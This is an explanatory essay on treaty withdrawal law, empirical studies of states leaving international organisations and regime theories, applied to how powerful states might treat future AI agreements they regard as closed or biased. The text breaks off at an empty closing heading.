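# Do states leave AI agreements they regard as closed or biased?

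## What counts as leaving an agreement, and what makes one closed or biased?

Governments have begun to make agreements about artificial intelligence, such as summit declarations and loose frameworks for chip supply chains. Other agreements, so far only proposed, would put binding limits on the most powerful systems. States that dislike an agreement often call it closed, meaning that it shuts them out, or biased, meaning that it favours someone else. People designing AI agreements worry about how a powerful state will then respond, and above all whether it will leave. The public record shows no case yet of a powerful state leaving a binding agreement that limits advanced AI. The evidence therefore comes from older fields, especially arms control, and any conclusions about AI are inferences from it.

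In political science, a regime is the set of rules, norms and decision procedures that states accept in one area, whether or not an organisation runs them. A state can break with a regime in at least seven ways, only one of which is withdrawal in the strict sense.

### Withdrawal and the acts that resemble it

Withdrawal, or exit, is a member's formal and lawful departure. In *Exiting Treaties*, the legal scholar Laurence Helfer (2005) stresses that it is both unilateral and public, because the leaving state doesn't need permission but must tell the other members. Burundi left the International Criminal Court (ICC) this way (Helfer 2019, *Taking Stock of Three Generations of Research on Treaty Exit*).

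Quiet non-compliance means that a state keeps its seat but breaks the rules in secret. For example, a party to a cap on AI training might run a larger job in an undeclared data centre. Helfer asks why any government would leave publicly when it could cheat privately with little chance of discovery. One reason is that leaving properly breaks no law, so no treaty tribunal can hold the state to account for ceasing to comply, and the remaining members don't gain the right to respond in kind that a breach would have given them. Withdrawal also lets a government protest publicly against an agreement it considers rigged, which it can't do by cheating in secret.

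Threatening to leave an agreement does not change a state's legal duties. Helfer cites a May 2017 news report that President Trump had threatened to quit NATO. The threat did not change American obligations.

A state suspends participation when it stops performing its obligations or stops attending, but stays a member. Governments sometimes describe a departure as a suspension only afterwards. Indonesia announced in 1965 that it was leaving the United Nations, whose Charter has no exit clause. It returned within a few years and, Helfer reports, went along with the UN's view that it had only temporarily stopped participating.

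In an expulsion, the other members remove a state from the agreement. The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which sets out the general law of treaties, has no rule called expulsion but allows something close to it. If a party to a weapons ban built the banned weapon, the other parties could agree unanimously to end the treaty between themselves and the violator.

Non-joining is a refusal to sign or ratify a treaty. It can do more damage than withdrawal, because some treaties bind nobody until particular states have joined. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, adopted in 1996, is one of these, so a required state can keep it from taking effect by doing nothing. It was still not in force when Helfer (2012) discussed it in *Terminating Treaties*.

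A state can also withdraw a signature, as the United States did when it "unsigned" the ICC's founding treaty. A state that has signed but not ratified a treaty must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object until it makes clear that it will not join, so withdrawing the signature ends that duty.

### The law of exit

The United Nations convention, in force since 1980, sets rules for written agreements between states under international law, whatever their title. Under Article 42, a state may leave such an agreement only as the agreement itself or the convention allows.

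Under Article 54 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state may leave a treaty in the way the treaty sets out, or at any time if all the parties consent. Helfer finds some exit clauses that let a state leave at any time, and others that let it leave only after a fixed number of years, at set intervals or when a particular event occurs. In a few treaties, a state leaves automatically once it ratifies a replacement.

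Under Article 56, a state is presumed to have no right to leave a treaty without an exit clause, unless it can show that the parties meant to allow withdrawal or that the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. It must then give at least twelve months' notice. Lawyers have never agreed on which treaties imply that right. Humphrey Waldock, who prepared an early draft for the International Law Commission (the UN body that works on codifying international law), would have allowed exit from commercial treaties and military alliances but not from peace or disarmament treaties. His list divided the Commission, which compromised on the vague wording of Article 56. Helfer also reports a random sample of 142 treaties by Barbara Koremenos and Allison Nau, in which more than half of the security agreements had no exit clause. If negotiators left an exit clause out of an AI treaty, their successors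 would have to argue over whether states could withdraw.

In 1997, North Korea tried to leave the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which has no exit clause. The UN's Human Rights Committee responded that no party could leave. The Secretary-General took the view that a party could leave only if every other party consented. North Korea filed its overdue report under the covenant in 2000.

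Article 60 concerns material breach, which means either repudiating the treaty without legal basis or violating a provision essential to its purpose. In a treaty with many members, a member specially affected by the breach may suspend the treaty towards the violator. Any innocent member may suspend its own performance if the breach radically changes every member's position, as could happen in disarmament, where one violator can endanger the rest. The innocent members can end the treaty outright only by unanimous agreement.

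Article 62 covers a fundamental change of circumstances, but its conditions are strict. The parties must not have foreseen the change, the old circumstances must have been an essential basis of their consent, and the change must radically transform their remaining duties. A state cannot rely on a change caused by its own breach. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) suggests that an AI treaty might meet this test if a non-member gained a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the members had. That seems doubtful, because negotiators would almost certainly foresee this possibility, and a foreseen change does not count.

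The convention does not make unfairness a ground for leaving. A treaty is void if an unlawful threat of force produced it, and fraud, corruption or certain errors can invalidate a state's consent. A state that freely accepted lopsided terms can't rely on these rules and has to use the treaty's exit clause, if there is one. Most exit clauses don't require a state to give reasons, and Helfer describes the typical notice as a stylised letter of two or three paragraphs. These notices therefore rarely show whether a state left because it considered the agreement biased.

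### Supreme interests and notice periods

Arms treaties require a withdrawing state to give reasons. The best-known wording is in Article X of the 1968 *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, which the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) publishes. A party may withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must notify all other parties and the UN Security Council three months in advance and state what the events are. Lawyers call this a supreme-interests clause. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union had almost the same clause.

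The words "if it decides" let the withdrawing state judge its own emergency, and the other parties get no vote on whether its reasons are good enough. But an imbalance that existed at signature is hardly an extraordinary event, so a state that objects to one will have to point to something that has happened since, such as a rival's breach or an inspection it regards as hostile. The clause also doesn't prevent every dispute over a withdrawal. Finke notes that the United Nations does not recognise North Korea's withdrawal from the NPT as legitimate.

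A three-month notice period is short. Helfer finds that twelve or six months is most common, and Finke proposes four for an AI treaty. The departing state must still meet all its obligations until the notice period ends, and it remains responsible afterwards for any breach it committed before then.

A state may revoke its notice of withdrawal at any point before the notice takes effect. Helfer records that South Africa and the Gambia both did so after announcing that they would leave the ICC. A count of exits that treats every notice as a withdrawal will therefore be too high.

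### Why a declaration needs no exit clause

None of these rules apply to a non-binding declaration. The International Law Commission is still defining such agreements. In June, the chair of its drafting committee, Fife (2026), presented a provisional definition in *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements*: a written agreement that as such creates no rights or obligations, and has no other binding effects, under international law. The committee uses the word "participants" instead of "parties".

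So a state has nothing to withdraw from. A government can announce that it is finished with a declaration, skip the next meeting or forget about it, without giving notice or reasons. Dropping a non-binding agreement may still have consequences, since Fife mentions that one can help in interpreting a treaty or affect a participant's domestic law. But no legal act marks the departure, which makes departures hard to count. This matters for AI because Pax Silica, the framework on AI, chip and mineral supply chains that the United States launched in December 2025, is non-binding.

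### What "closed" and "biased" mean

"Closed" can refer to an agreement's membership, decisions or benefits. Membership is closed when only invited states can join. Decisions are closed when any state can join but a few members hold vetoes or settle the rules among themselves. Benefits are closed when a state has a seat and a vote but does not receive the technology, information or trade it joined for.

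A state that calls an agreement biased is objecting to how the rules treat the states under them. The terms may be unequal, so that some members have duties that others don't. The procedure may be unfair, for example because the judges have a stake in the outcome. Or the rules may be fair on paper but applied selectively, as when inspectors search one member's facilities but accept another member's claims without checking them.

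Real complaints tend to mix these. Several Latin American states, including Bolivia and Ecuador, denounced investment agreements around 2010. In Helfer's summary, they charged that the system was not transparent, that it ignored economic differences between members and that its arbitrators favoured investors. Senegal's case is harder to classify, because its complaint could be called unequal terms or closed benefits. In 1971 it denounced two conventions on the law of the sea because they had, in its president's words, "profited the wealthier, the better equipped". He objected less to any special privilege in the text than to who could use the rules, since poor coastal states could only watch as others overfished the waters next to their own. The United Kingdom did not argue this point and replied that Senegal had no right to leave.

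Anyone can check a treaty's text for its membership and voting rules. Showing that the rules are applied selectively is much harder, because it requires comparing similar cases. A state with something to hide also has a strong incentive to allege selective application.

The NPT is open in some respects and closed in others, sometimes within a single heading:

| Aspect | Rule in the NPT | Open or closed? |
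|---|---|---|
| Membership | Any state may join at any time (Article IX) | Open |
| Decision to extend the treaty | A majority of the parties decides (Article X) | Open |
| Decision to amend it | A majority must approve, including every nuclear-weapon state and every party on the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (Article VIII) | Closed to most: a few hold vetoes |
| Peaceful nuclear technology | All parties have a right to take part in exchanges (Article IV) | Open, at least on paper |
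| Status of nuclear-weapon state | Only for states that exploded a device before 1 January 1967 (Article IX) | Closed |

UNODA (2010) reported that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) had 189 member states, the widest membership of any multilateral disarmament agreement. But *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's Gordian Knot* (Hood, 2026) explains that only China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States may possess nuclear weapons under the treaty. Only the other members must accept international safeguards on their nuclear material. Governments can therefore be right to call the NPT either open or closed, depending on which articles they have in mind.

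### What a dissatisfied state can do

A state that regards an agreement as closed or biased can stay in and bargain for changes, which the economist Albert Hirschman called voice, as opposed to exit. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties gives this some legal support: unless the treaty provides otherwise, every party may take part in deciding what to do about a proposed amendment. The state can also leave, or stay out if it has not yet joined. Staying out has no legal penalty, since a treaty creates no duties for a state that has not consented to them. Finally, the state can build a rival body, an organisation meant to compete with one whose rules it rejects.

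States can combine leaving an agreement with founding a rival body or pressing for changes to the old one. Iceland left the whaling convention in 1992, founded the North Atlantic Marine Mammal Commission with other pro-whaling states, and rejoined the convention in 2002. The United States left UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific organisation, in 1984 and returned in 2003 after UNESCO had dealt with some of its complaints. Helfer interprets the US departure as a way to gain more say in UNESCO, using the loss of American money as pressure.

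The choice also depends on whether the agreement shuts states out or admits them without giving them a real say. A state that cannot join has no membership to give up and cannot argue for changes as a member, so it can only stay out or build an alternative. A member with no real say can still leave, and threatening to do so may be its best leverage.

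## How often do states withdraw, and which states do it?

Governments threaten to leave international organisations far more often than they leave. In *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?*, the political scientists von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2026) estimate that governments carry out only about 10% of their threats. They count 387 withdrawals between 1914 and 2022, or three or four a year across all the countries and organisations in their data.

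Some of the threats in that 90% succeeded. When President Trump threatened in 2018 to take the United States out of NATO, he complained that the alliance was obsolete and that its costs were shared unfairly. Other members sped up spending increases they had agreed to in 2014, and the United States stayed. A government that gets what it wants has no reason to leave, so not all of these threats were bluffs. The figure also depends on how angry or specific a remark must be for researchers to count it as a threat.

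### What the datasets count

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas searched news archives for exits since 1914 and supplemented the results with the organisations' own records. They include an organisation only if a treaty created it and it has at least three member states, a secretariat and regular meetings. Their full list has 488 exits. About a fifth are suspensions, in which the other members force a state out, as the Council of the Baltic Sea States did to Russia after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine.

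*International Authority, Democracies, and Exit from International Organizations* (Daßler and Heinkelmann-Wild, 2021) uses an earlier version of this dataset and counts one state's membership of one organisation in one year as a single observation. It records 188 withdrawals in about 162,000 observations, so a member had roughly a 1 in 860 chance of announcing in any given year that it would leave.

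Counts of treaty withdrawals are much larger, since a treaty doesn't need an organisation to run it. Bang-Jensen's 2022 University of Washington dissertation, *Principled and Pragmatic Exit*, found over 4,800 withdrawals in the UN's archive of registered treaties. Schmidt's *Damaged Relations* also used UN records but kept only treaties with several parties. It found 1,430 withdrawals, of which 572 were unilateral, meaning that one state left while others remained bound. States ratified the same treaties 74,255 times, or about 130 times for every unilateral exit.

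| Source | What counts as one case | Period | Withdrawals | Where the cases come from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| von Borzyskowski and Vabulas | A state leaves a treaty-based organisation | 1914–2022 | 387 | News archives and organisations' records |
| Daßler and Heinkelmann-Wild | A state announces that it will leave one of 493 organisations | 1945–2014 | 188 | Earlier version of the dataset above |
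| Bang-Jensen | A state leaves a registered treaty | 1919–2019 | Over 4,800 | UN treaty archive |
| Schmidt | A state leaves one of 2,579 multilateral treaties | 1945–2010 | 1,430, of which 572 unilateral | UN treaty series |

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas find no rise in withdrawals over the century, although departures cluster in times of upheaval. The Axis powers and others left the League of Nations and the International Labour Organization from 1935 to 1940, and the Soviet Union and its allies left several UN bodies from 1949 to 1952. Bang-Jensen finds that treaty exits peaked during decolonisation and at the end of the Cold War.

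The count of 387 stops in 2022, so it can't show whether the second Trump administration has broken the pattern. In January 2026 the United States announced that it would leave 66 international bodies. According to von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, only a handful of these are among the about 90 formal intergovernmental organisations to which the United States belongs. The list left out the UN itself, where the United States has a Security Council veto, and the World Bank, where it has the largest voting share.

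About half of the states that leave later return, according to the 2026 brief, while *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2024) puts the share at 40%. The United States left 12 organisations between 1919 and 2011 and rejoined six of them, after absences of between 5 and 52 years, with a median of 14. A member's return after 14 years would be of little help to an AI agreement, because the technology changes so much in a single year.

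### Why arms limits are hard to find in the data

States seem to leave security agreements less often than other agreements. Bang-Jensen finds more withdrawals from economic, labour and environmental treaties than from security treaties. Schmidt identifies 222 cases in which a state was the first to leave a treaty unilaterally, and only nine of them involved security treaties. That is about 4 per 100 security treaties, compared with about 12 per 100 economic treaties.

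A treaty limiting advanced AI would not necessarily be as durable. The "security" category includes alliances and agreements on stationing troops as well as arms limits, and nine cases are too few to analyse each type separately. Some of the most important arms treaties are also missing. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty had only two parties, so it is excluded both from the data on organisations, which must have at least three members, and from Schmidt's data, which cover only multilateral treaties. An AI treaty between only the United States and China would be excluded for the same reason. Schmidt adds that UN records don't include states that stop complying without giving notice.

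The low withdrawal rates also reflect which states join. A badly lopsided treaty might keep all its members because the states it disadvantaged most had refused to sign it.

### Outliers and declining powers

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas argue that states usually withdraw as a last-ditch attempt to bargain for change, and they identify two kinds of state that are likely to leave.

One type of state that withdraws is the outlier, whose preferred policies have moved away from those of the other members. An outlier is more likely to dislike what the organisation does and has fewer allies to help change it from inside.

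The other is a state whose power is declining relative to others. Suppose a state pays 30% of an organisation's budget today and expects to pay 20% in ten years. Its departure would hurt the others more now than later, so if it wants better terms, it should press for them while its threat to leave is strongest. A rising state can expect more bargaining power in future negotiations, so it does better to accept terms it dislikes and wait.

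The evidence that outliers withdraw is considerably stronger than the evidence that declining powers do. The 2026 brief gives no effect sizes for either claim, but Daßler and Heinkelmann-Wild test both on the 1945–2014 data. They use votes in the UN General Assembly to measure how far a state's preferences are from those of the average member of each organisation. Each extra unit of distance multiplies the odds of withdrawal by about 2.9 (a coefficient of 1.067, with a standard error of 0.167). The coefficient for changes in power is −1.203, with a standard error of 0.867. The negative sign fits the theory that states losing power leave more often, but the standard error is too large to rule out no effect. Their measure of power is also the change in military capabilities from one year to the next, which could easily miss a decline that takes decades. The declining-power argument may well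 be right, but this test doesn't confirm it.

The same model shows that democracies leave more often than autocracies. Going from the most autocratic score to the most democratic one multiplies the odds of leaving by about 3.3. Bang-Jensen's results for treaties agree. Canada, Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan, none of them hostile to international cooperation, are among the states most prone to leaving, even after allowing for how many treaties they join. Nationalism, which gets much of the blame in the press, does not predict withdrawal in Daßler and Heinkelmann-Wild's model, and von Borzyskowski and Vabulas find no systematic link either.

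The odds that a member will withdraw are also about 21 times as high if the organisation's largest economy left the year before. After the United Kingdom quit the UN Industrial Development Organization in 2012, eight more states left by 2017, including France, Belgium and Denmark. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas caution that the later withdrawals may not have been imitation, because several members can share a complaint and act on it separately. They describe most withdrawals as one-offs.

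None of this measures perceived bias directly. UN votes show how much a state disagrees with others about world politics, but a state can disagree with most members and still accept that the organisation's procedures are fair. A state shut out of a technology-sharing agreement may also want the same technology the members want, and its votes would then make it look like a satisfied member.

There is little evidence on why states leave agreements. Schmidt notes that the UN treaty series doesn't record their reasons. Bang-Jensen separates principled exits, in which a state rejects a treaty's norms, from pragmatic ones, in which it expects to face consequences for breaking the rules. Burundi's departure from the International Criminal Court is a pragmatic example. A state could allege bias in either case. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas report in a 2024 article that states rarely leave because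 they think an organisation no longer serves its purpose. They also studied threats to leave, and almost half of the governments that made them cited dissatisfaction with the organisation's performance. But poor performance and bias are different complaints, and none of these studies reports how many leavers alleged bias.

### Does a more powerful organisation lose more members?

An AI treaty with majority voting and independent inspectors would give an international body considerable authority over its members. Researchers disagree about whether such authority makes exit more likely. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas tested for a link in several ways and found no systematic one. In their data, states are no more likely to leave organisations with tough enforcement than other organisations.

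Daßler and Heinkelmann-Wild reach the opposite conclusion, although they use the same pair's record of withdrawals. They look separately at pooling and delegation. An organisation has pooled authority if it makes binding decisions by majority vote, so a member can be bound by a decision it voted against. They score delegation from 0 to 6. An independent secretariat adds three points, and powers to monitor members, enforce rules and settle disputes account for the other three.

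With other factors held at their averages, pooling more than doubles the chance that a member leaves. An organisation with the highest delegation score is almost four times as likely to lose a given member as one with the lowest. But the yearly chance that a member leaves is only about 0.12%, so even a fourfold increase keeps it below 0.5%.

The effect of pooling and delegation also depends heavily on the member state. They make almost no difference among states whose preferences are close to those of the other members. The effect is strongest for democracies that are outliers, and for autocracies it isn't distinguishable from zero. Daßler and Heinkelmann-Wild argue that voters punish a government for international decisions it could not block, while an autocrat has less to fear from the public.

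Part of the disagreement probably comes from measurement. The established databases of international authority cover too few organisations for a study of something as rare as withdrawal, so Daßler and Heinkelmann-Wild built their own scores. The scores correlate strongly with one of those databases, but Daßler and Heinkelmann-Wild call them a rough approximation. Bang-Jensen's work on treaties gives their findings some support, because treaties that delegate tasks and use precise language lose more members. But treaties with stronger obligations, especially dispute-resolution procedures, may lose fewer.

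I would be wrong to treat either side as having settled this.

The two sets of results would be consistent if authority rarely causes disputes by itself but makes existing ones harder to tolerate. A democracy that already disagrees with most members would then be the most likely to withdraw.

### What leaving costs

The losses a state suffers by leaving a treaty are hard to measure, because a government that leaves may be turning away from cooperation in general, and its relations with other countries might have worsened anyway. Schmidt addresses this by comparing the reactions of countries that belonged to the abandoned treaty with the reactions of countries that did not. If the government's general turn away from cooperation were the only cause, both groups should react in the same way.

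For each country, he counts the treaties it ratifies each year that already include the leaver. He then matches members of the abandoned treaty with non-members that were similar over the previous four years on measures including trade with the leaver, level of democracy and how often they had joined treaties with the leaver. Finally, he compares how each group's ratifications changed after the exit. He uses only the 222 first departures, because one exit can prompt others and blur the comparison.

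Over the seven years after an exit, the members ratified 7.9% fewer treaties with the leaver, relative to the matched non-members. The gap was 5.3% after one year and reached 9.8% after four. A typical treaty has about 25 members, which together would normally deposit 368 ratifications of the leaver's other treaties over those seven years, and after an exit they deposit about 29 fewer. Schmidt also reran the analysis as though each exit had happened two years earlier and found no significant drop, so the members do not seem to have been reducing their ratifications before the exit. He can't exclude every hidden difference between the groups, such as how much the treaty mattered to each country.

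When a state leaves a treaty, the partners it left behind penalise it, but countries outside the treaty did not change their behaviour. This is evidence against the common idea that leaving one agreement damages a state's reputation everywhere. The penalty is larger when the state is a major power, and leaving an economic or security treaty also reduces cooperation in other fields.

The penalty for withdrawing can also fade. After France withdrew from NATO's agreement on the status of forces in 1966, other NATO members joined fewer treaties with it. By 1972 their ratifications had returned to the earlier level.

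Withdrawal can also harm a state's standing. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2025), in *The Consequences of IO Withdrawal for Exiting States*, find that withdrawal goes together with worse political-risk ratings and weaker investor confidence. It also lowers a state's chance of winning a temporary seat on the UN Security Council. But material losses were limited in their tests on economic organisations. One reason they give is that states tend to leave organisations where they have substitutes or something to gain. The average loss therefore understates what the states that stayed would have lost by leaving.

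Twenty-nine missing ratifications, spread over 25 countries and seven years, might deter a government that is merely irritated, but they seem unlikely to deter a major power that believes an AI agreement endangers its security.

### When a departure kills the organisation

The League of Nations had 58 members at its peak and 23 when it dissolved in 1946, which is one reason people expect withdrawals to bring organisations down. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024) tested this on 532 organisations from 1909 to 2014, 136 of which died. They counted an organisation as dead if it fell below three members, closed its secretariat or went ten years without a full meeting, unless another body replaced or absorbed it. They used a Cox model, a standard method in survival research, to estimate whether a withdrawal in one year raised the risk of death in the next.

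On average, one state's withdrawal doesn't cause an organisation to end, and neither does the loss of several members at once. Only about 13% of withdrawals were followed by the organisation's end at any later date.

The exception is the loss of a founding member, which is associated with about five times the risk of the organisation ceasing to exist (a coefficient of 1.664), though the margin of error runs from about 1.4 to 20 times. The departure may be a symptom of trouble that would have ended the organisation anyway. In the Common Afro-Malagasy Economic Organization, a group of former French colonies, members disagreed about their relations with France and about the organisation's purpose. One founder left in 1965 and three more in 1974, and the organisation ceased to exist in 1985.

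The results are very different for economically powerful members. Of the 51 organisations that lost one, only five later ceased to exist, and in the model such exits are associated with longer survival. Some organisations reform after the loss. When the United States left the UN Industrial Development Organization in the mid-1990s, the organisation lost a quarter of its budget. It cut staff and restructured, and Britain and Germany decided to stay because of the reforms, although the United States never returned.

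The coefficient for withdrawals by powerful members is about −37, which implies that an organisation has practically no risk of dying in the year after one leaves. An estimate that extreme usually means the data contain no such deaths. It doesn't show that an organisation benefits from losing a great power, and it can't be used to measure how much protection a departure gives. "Powerful" is also a loose category here. It includes any state among the three largest economies in an organisation, so a fairly poor country can qualify in a small regional body.

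The United States or China could easily be both a founder of an AI agreement and one of its largest economies, in which case the two findings support opposite conclusions. Survival is also an easy standard to meet. An AI agreement could lose either country and still count as surviving if it kept its secretariat and held one full meeting every ten years, even if the country that left trained any systems it wanted.

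## What do theories of international regimes predict about withdrawal?

Past withdrawals involve few great powers and hardly any arms limits, so they can't show what the United States or China would do about an AI agreement it resented. Theories of international regimes offer predictions based on their explanations of why states keep to agreements. The survey *Theories of international regimes* sorts these theories into three schools. Realists explain regimes by power, neoliberals (also called institutionalists) by interests, and cognitivists by knowledge. Constructivists, who argue that shared norms shape what states want, are close to the cognitivists.

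### Realists: relative gains and declining powers

Realists start from anarchy, the absence of any authority that could make states keep their promises. A partner may later become an enemy, so a government has to care whether the partner gains more from an agreement than it does. Joseph Grieco developed this argument in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988). His main claim, quoted in Lieshout's *Neo-institutional realism* (1992), is that a state whose partners are gaining more "will decline to join, will leave, or will sharply limit its commitment", even if it also gains a great deal.

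Grieco also put the idea into a formula:

U = V − k(W − V)

In Grieco's formula, an agreement is worth V − k(W − V) to a state, where V is what the state gains, W is what its partner gains, and k measures how much the state minds the gap. Grieco thought k was always above zero, even between allies. Lieshout gives the example of a state that expects 25 from an agreement while its partner expects 60. If k is 0.7, the agreement is worth 25 − 0.7 × 35 = 0.5 to the state, so it cooperates. If k is 0.8, the agreement is worth −3, so it refuses. Lieshout argues that the formula is milder than Grieco's prose, in which the state refuses any deal that favours its partner.

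Lieshout's other criticism, which matters more for withdrawal, is that Grieco looks at the gap inside the agreement and ignores what would happen without it. A state may resent an ally gaining more from their alliance, but it will still join if the alternative is destruction by a common enemy. The same reasoning applies to leaving. Suppose, for illustration, that k is 0.5 and that a state gets 4 from an agreement while its rival gets 8. The agreement is then worth 2 to the state. If the state left, it would get 3 and its rival 9, an outcome worth 0 to it, so it should stay even though the agreement plainly favours its rival. A realist therefore needs to know how the two states would compare after the exit, which can't be inferred from a complaint about bias.

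Scholars still dispute how often relative gains matter. Duncan Snidal and Robert Powell built models in which the effect varies with the circumstances. In *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation*, an exchange with both of them, Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions avoided the realist argument. He found Powell's model constructive but thought it left out other reasons why states care about gaps in gains. Lieshout adds that states are less sensitive to these gaps when their capabilities differ greatly. If he is right, an agreement between the United States and China would be difficult, because neither is far enough ahead to ignore the other's gains.

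Hegemonic stability theory holds that a dominant state, or hegemon, creates international regimes and that they decay when it declines. It implies that a declining hegemon will stop upholding rules that no longer suit it. The United States did something like this on 15 August 1971, when it unilaterally broke the Bretton Woods monetary arrangements. But the political scientist Robert Keohane pointed out in *After Hegemony* (1984) that cooperation did not collapse as American dominance eroded during the 1970s. The trade and monetary regimes weakened, but the organisations at their centre survived. For some years before 1971, the United States had also followed monetary rules that restricted its freedom of action. A simple theory of power has trouble explaining either the continued cooperation or the earlier restraint.

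### Institutionalists: the cost of starting again

Keohane accepts the realist assumption that governments are selfish, but argues that they often have good reason to stay in a regime. He starts with the used-car market, where a buyer who can't tell a sound car from a bad one may refuse even a fair price. Similarly, a government that can't tell whether its partners will keep their word may refuse a useful agreement. Regimes reduce this problem by setting standards for judging behaviour, monitoring members and bringing officials into regular contact. They also make the next deal easier to negotiate.

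These benefits are hard to create from nothing, so Keohane concludes that regimes are easier to maintain than to build. He borrows a model of cooperation between large firms from the economist Oliver Williamson. In the model, it takes much worse conditions to break up existing cooperation than to prevent it from forming. A state may therefore remain in a regime it would refuse to join if negotiations started today. Keohane even expects regimes to persist when every member would prefer somewhat different rules.

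If each regime stood alone, a government would abandon it once a feasible alternative served it better, but governments belong to many regimes at once, and breaking the rules of one can hurt them in others. Keohane imagines a government under pressure from domestic manufacturers to restrict imports of nuts and bolts. A quota might make sense on that issue alone, but it could make foreign governments less willing to open their markets to the country's semiconductors. So the government has to weigh such losses before it breaks the rules.

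Keohane puts little faith in formal punishment. When he wrote, members of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) had invoked its retaliation provisions only once, and without effect. He relies more on reputation, because governments choose their partners partly by how those partners have behaved before. But this argument doesn't account for lawful exit, which Helfer complains that theorists mostly ignored when they gave states a choice between cooperating and defecting. A state that gives proper notice has kept its word in a narrow sense, so its reputation may suffer less than if it had cheated. Schmidt's finding that only the abandoned partners reduced their cooperation also suggests that leaving does damage a state's reputation, but with fewer states than Keohane's reasoning implies.

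Keohane's theory predicts that a powerful member with a grievance will evade the rules and try to reform them well before it withdraws. American trade policy in the 1970s and early 1980s fits this prediction. The United States protected its manufacturers largely through "voluntary" export restraints, under which foreign countries agreed to limit their own sales. Import quotas would have needed less negotiation and earned more for American firms or the government, but they would have violated GATT rules directly.

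Keohane's argument gives less reason to expect states to stay in a new AI agreement. Members of a two-year-old treaty would have few established channels and little shared information to lose by leaving. Keohane also warns that agreements to share research tend to attract weak states, which can gain a lot while contributing little, and that strong states have less reason to take part. A country that led in AI might have little reason to stay in an agreement whose main benefit was access to other members' technology.

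Secrecy can also stop an agreement from forming. According to Keohane, outsiders who know less than the insiders expect an unfair bargain and hesitate to agree. Even when they are wrong, their suspicion blocks deals that would have benefited both sides. He thinks governments that make decisions in secret have the same problem, since they struggle to convince partners that they are committed.

### Constructivists: norms that members accept

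In Keohane's theory, governments comply with agreements because they benefit from doing so. Constructivists expect a state that has accepted a norm to follow it without calculating each time whether it benefits. If such a state is unhappy with an agreement, it will tend to argue from the agreement's own principles, for example by accusing other members of applying them inconsistently. A state that never accepted the norms will leave when the benefits fall.

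Norms can also support leaving. Sovereignty is itself a norm, and a treaty's exit clause implies that leaving can be legitimate. Under a supreme-interests clause, a government can present withdrawal as what a responsible state would do in an emergency.

*Is Distributive Justice a Necessary Condition for a High Level of Regime Robustness?* (Hasenclever, Mayer and Rittberger, 2000) discusses John Ruggie's observation that successful multilateral regimes lead members to expect "diffuse reciprocity", a rough equality of benefits across many issues and over a long time. A member with this expectation can tolerate losing a particular dispute, but it has a much stronger complaint if it concludes that the rules will keep producing losses.

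Hasenclever and colleagues also identify a clear difference between the schools. They note that if a fair agreement and a biased one benefit a state equally, it is difficult to explain why a purely selfish state would be more loyal to the fair one. The explanation is easy if states have a sense of justice, because they will tolerate a rival's gains that they consider deserved and resent gains that they don't. In Grieco's formula, k would then depend on how the gap arose as well as on who the rival was. Legitimacy would therefore be a separate cause of staying or leaving, and would need its own evidence.

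### Exit, voice and loyalty

Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) examines decline in firms, organisations and states. An unhappy customer usually exits by going to another firm, while an unhappy member of a club or party is more likely to use voice, which means pressing for change from within. Loyalty delays exit, which gives voice time to work.

Exit and voice affect each other. Complaints carry more weight when the person complaining could leave. But if leaving is too easy, the members who care most about quality, and who would have fought to improve the organisation, may go first. Hirschman also noticed that some departures are never complete. Parents can take their child out of a bad public school, but they still live in a community that the school has educated badly. Similarly, a state that left an AI safety treaty would still face the risks from everyone else's systems.

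Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas describe a threat that worked as Hirschman would expect. In 2018 President Trump threatened to take the United States out of the Universal Postal Union, which coordinates international mail. He won lower costs for the United States, particularly compared with China, and withdrew the threat before the waiting period ended. Powerful members can also leave together. Helfer recounts how the United States and the European Communities ended the Uruguay Round of trade talks. They withdrew from the old GATT, which gave developing countries special benefits, and ratified the new World Trade Organization agreement as a single package. Developing countries then had to accept a broad set of obligations that favoured American and European interests.

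In *Renegotiating the World Order*, Lipscy argues that whether a state can make a believable threat to leave depends on the policy area. Many kinds of donor can give development aid, so a member unhappy with the World Bank can pursue its aims elsewhere. But lending in a financial crisis requires worldwide oversight, a lot of money at short notice and political cover for imposing unpopular conditions. These requirements favour one universal institution, which leaves members of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) with poor alternatives.

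In the early 1980s Japan, which had become the world's second-largest economy, wanted more votes and more Japanese staff in the World Bank and the IMF, and it threatened to withhold money. Lipscy reports that Japan got its way much faster in the World Bank than in the IMF. The two institutions have identical membership, as his article *Explaining Institutional Change* notes, so differences between the member states can't explain why the World Bank changed sooner.

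In Lipscy's theory, good outside options make institutions more willing to adjust, so a dissatisfied member may get what it wants and stay. Members leave when the institution refuses to adjust or can't. Where members lack good outside options, an institution can remain unfair for decades without losing any of them, so full membership is poor evidence that members are content.

Lipscy also describes a dispute in which two states had the same grievance but only one left, so the grievance alone doesn't explain the outcomes. In June 1926 Brazil and Spain announced that they would leave the League of Nations because its Council had offered Germany a permanent seat and denied them one. Brazil objected that no state from the Americas had such a seat. The League offered both countries "semi-permanent" seats, which they could keep as long as the other members re-elected them, and both refused. Spain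 later cancelled its withdrawal, but Brazil left and never came back. Spain, as a European state, may have had more to lose by leaving a League that dealt largely with European security.

### When leaving pays

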